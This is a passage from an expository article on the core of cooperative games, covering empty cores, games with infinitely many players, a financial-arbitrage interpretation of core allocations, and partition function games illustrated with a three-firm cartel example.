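Players 1 and 2 can spend their two units on good 1 and get 4/3 each, so at least one of them must get 4/3 or more in any core allocation. With three units to spend, this requires at least one unit of good 1. Player 3 then gets at most −2/3 + 2/3 = 0. But player 3 could get 1/3 alone by buying good 2, so the core is empty.

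Even when the core is nonempty, combining everyone's favourite plans may not produce a core outcome. Suppose two players each have one unit of budget and value their own favourite good at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third good at 2/3. If each pays for their favourite, both get 1, but if they spend both units on the third good, both get 4/3.

Owen's method finds a core allocation by solving a single linear program. For these games, Scarf's theorem guarantees a core outcome but does not provide a fast way to find one. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that checking whether a given outcome is in the core is co-NP-complete, even with one resource, equal budgets and no disliked goods. A coalition that could do better by leaving can prove this quickly by presenting its plan, but no known method always lets a transit agency show quickly that no such coalition exists.

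### Infinitely many players

Economists sometimes model a very large market with infinitely many traders. A list of individual payoffs may then not determine what each coalition gets. If a payoff is spread evenly over a continuum of people, for example, each person gets 0 but large groups get a positive amount. An allocation μ therefore assigns a total μ(S) to each coalition S. It must be additive, so that μ(S ∪ T) = μ(S) + μ(T) when S and T have no member in common, and bounded, so that all the totals lie between two fixed numbers.

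The core conditions are otherwise the same: μ(N) = v(N), and μ(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. The definition of a balanced game is also the same, with finitely many coalitions in each balanced collection. David Schmeidler proved in 1967 that a game with no negative values has a nonempty core exactly when it is balanced. Bartl and Pintér (2022), in *On Balanced Games with Infinitely Many Players*, extended this to every game that is bounded below, meaning that no coalition's value is below some fixed number.

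The lower bound L limits the size of the payoffs in a core allocation. The players with negative payoffs must receive at least L in total, so the others receive at most v(N) − L. The absolute values of all the payoffs therefore add up to at most v(N) − 2L. The allocations within this limit form a compact set, so infinitely many core conditions can all hold together if every finite selection of them can hold within that set.

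Bartl and Pintér thus need to satisfy only finitely many coalitions at a time. These coalitions divide the players into finitely many blocks, and each chosen coalition contains either all of a block or none of it. Treating each block as one player gives a finite balanced game, which has a core allocation by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Giving each block's payoff to one of its members then satisfies all the chosen coalitions.

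Without the lower bound, the theorem fails. Cornet and Pintér (2026), in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, give an example whose players are the natural numbers. The coalitions are the sets A that are finite or leave out only finitely many players, and

v(A) = the number of players in A, if A is finite,
v(A) = −(the number of players outside A), if A leaves out finitely many.

The grand coalition leaves nobody out, so v(N) = 0. The game is additive. For instance, players 1 and 2 together are worth 2 and everyone else together is worth −2, which add up to v(N). In an additive game, the weighted sum of coalition values over any balanced collection equals v(N), so the game is balanced.

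Suppose μ is a core allocation. A coalition A must receive at least v(A), and the players outside A must receive at least −v(A). The two payoffs add up to 0, so A receives exactly v(A). The first n players therefore receive n for every n, so μ is unbounded. Since allocations must be bounded, the core is empty.

The example depends on that requirement, since v itself would be a core allocation if unbounded allocations were allowed. That allocation would be a strange way to divide 0, because every player would receive 1 and no identifiable player would bear the losses that balance these gains.

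A balanced game with infinitely many players can have an empty core even if the coalitions' values are bounded above. In a balanced game described by Bartl and Pintér, no coalition is worth more than 1.5. Player 1 is worth 1 alone and 1 + 1/n with player n, any other finite coalition is worth 0, and a coalition that leaves out finitely many players is worth minus the sum of 1/n over those players. Player 1 must receive exactly 1, so every other player n must receive at least 1/n. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so the core is empty.

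### Core allocations as asset prices

Cornet and Pintér derive the theorem for infinitely many players from a result about financial markets. Today an investor buys assets whose payoffs depend on which state occurs tomorrow. The states represent the players, and each coalition A corresponds to an asset that pays 1 if the state that occurs is in A. For a game about earnings, the price of this asset is the coalition's ceiling, which is v(N) minus the value of the players outside A.

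For the three firms at c = 72, the assets that pay only in state 1, 2 or 3 cost 32, 22 and 12 respectively. An asset that pays 1 in every state costs 72. An investor can buy the three single-state assets for 66 and sell the asset that pays in every state for 72. Tomorrow's payoffs cancel in every state, so the investor keeps a riskless profit of 6 today, which is called an arbitrage. The 6 is also the amount that the firms could not hand out without exceeding a firm's ceiling.

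At c = 80, the single-state assets cost 40, 30 and 20, and there is no arbitrage. The core allocation (40, 25, 15) assigns each state a value no higher than its asset's price, and the values add up to 80, the price of the certain payment.

Cornet and Pintér price other payoffs by dividing them into layers. An asset that pays 5, 3 and 2 in the three states pays 2 in every state, another 1 in states 1 and 2, and another 2 in state 1 alone. At c = 80, these layers cost 160 + 80 + 80 = 320. The core allocation values the same asset at 200 + 75 + 30 = 305, again no more than the price.

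In 2025 Cornet proved that a linear valuation, which values several assets together at the sum of their separate values, exists exactly when there is no arbitrage, provided that the prices of small payoffs are bounded above. If a game is balanced, there is no arbitrage, and a lower bound on the game's values ensures that these prices are bounded above. The resulting valuation is a core allocation.

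This is a new proof of Bartl and Pintér's theorem rather than a stronger result, but it needs fewer assumptions than Cornet's earlier derivation. In the other direction, balanced games with an empty core show that the pricing theorem would be false without its condition on prices.

### When earnings depend on outsiders

A firm that leaves a cartel earns more if its former partners keep their prices high than if they start a price war, so its value v(S) is undefined until we specify how the outsiders will react. *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms* (2016) credits Robert Thrall and William Lucas with introducing games in partition function form in 1963. In these games, a coalition's earnings depend on how all the other players have grouped themselves. Any fixed assumption about the outsiders turns such a game into an ordinary one, to which the Bondareva–Shapley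 theorem applies, but whether a core allocation exists can depend on the assumption.

Suppose three firms have the same costs and sell the same product. The price is 12 above the unit cost when nothing is on sale and falls by 1 for each unit sold. Firms that cooperate act as one seller, and separate sellers choose their output independently. With k sellers, each earns (12/(k + 1))², which is 36 for one seller, 16 for each of two and 9 for each of three. The three firms therefore earn 36 by cooperating, and the core depends on what the outsiders do if some of them leave:

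| Reaction of the outsiders | Value of one firm | Value of a pair | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the market | 0 | 0 | Every division of 36 without negative payoffs |
| Split up | 9 | 16 | Contains (12, 12, 12) |
| Stay together | 16 | 16 | Empty |

If the other two firms stay together when one leaves, the firm that leaves can earn 16. Keeping all three in the cartel would then require 48, but the cartel earns only 36. If the other two split up, the firm that leaves earns only 9, and an equal split of 12 each is stable.

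The most cautious assumption is that outsiders will flood the market, because a coalition's value is then only what it can earn whatever the outsiders do. This assumption gives coalitions their lowest values and therefore produces the largest core. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) notes that cores based on such pessimistic assumptions are known to be large. In the example, the threat is not very believable, because outsiders who drive the price down to cost also earn nothing.

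*Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels* (Yerramalli, Jain and Mitra, 2012) uses a less cautious assumption, that the outsiders group themselves in the way that is worst for the coalition but otherwise act normally. In the three-firm example, the worst case for a lone firm is that the other two stay separate, because it earns less against two rivals than against one. In games where mergers between outsiders harm everyone else, the worst case is that all the outsiders merge.

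Yerramalli and colleagues also consider outsiders who choose the grouping with the highest total for themselves. If one of the three firms leaves, the other two earn 16 together but 18 separately, so they would split up. The core is therefore nonempty under this assumption. The assumption seems the most convincing one for this market, although an existing contract might keep the two remaining firms together.

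The same contrast appears with more firms. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) studies an oligopoly, a market with a few competing sellers, in which costs can differ. The core is never empty if the firms outside a coalition act separately, but if they stay together, it is empty whenever the market has more than two firms and their costs are close enough. *Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011) also finds a nonempty core in its market when outsiders act separately.

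A coalition may not know how the outsiders will react. In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) let the coalition assign probabilities to the possible groupings of the outsiders, and derive conditions on these beliefs that guarantee a nonempty core in symmetric games. In the example, suppose a firm that leaves expects the other two to stay together with probability p and to split up otherwise. It then expects to earn 16p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 7p. An equal split gives it 12, so the core is nonempty exactly when p is at most 3/7.
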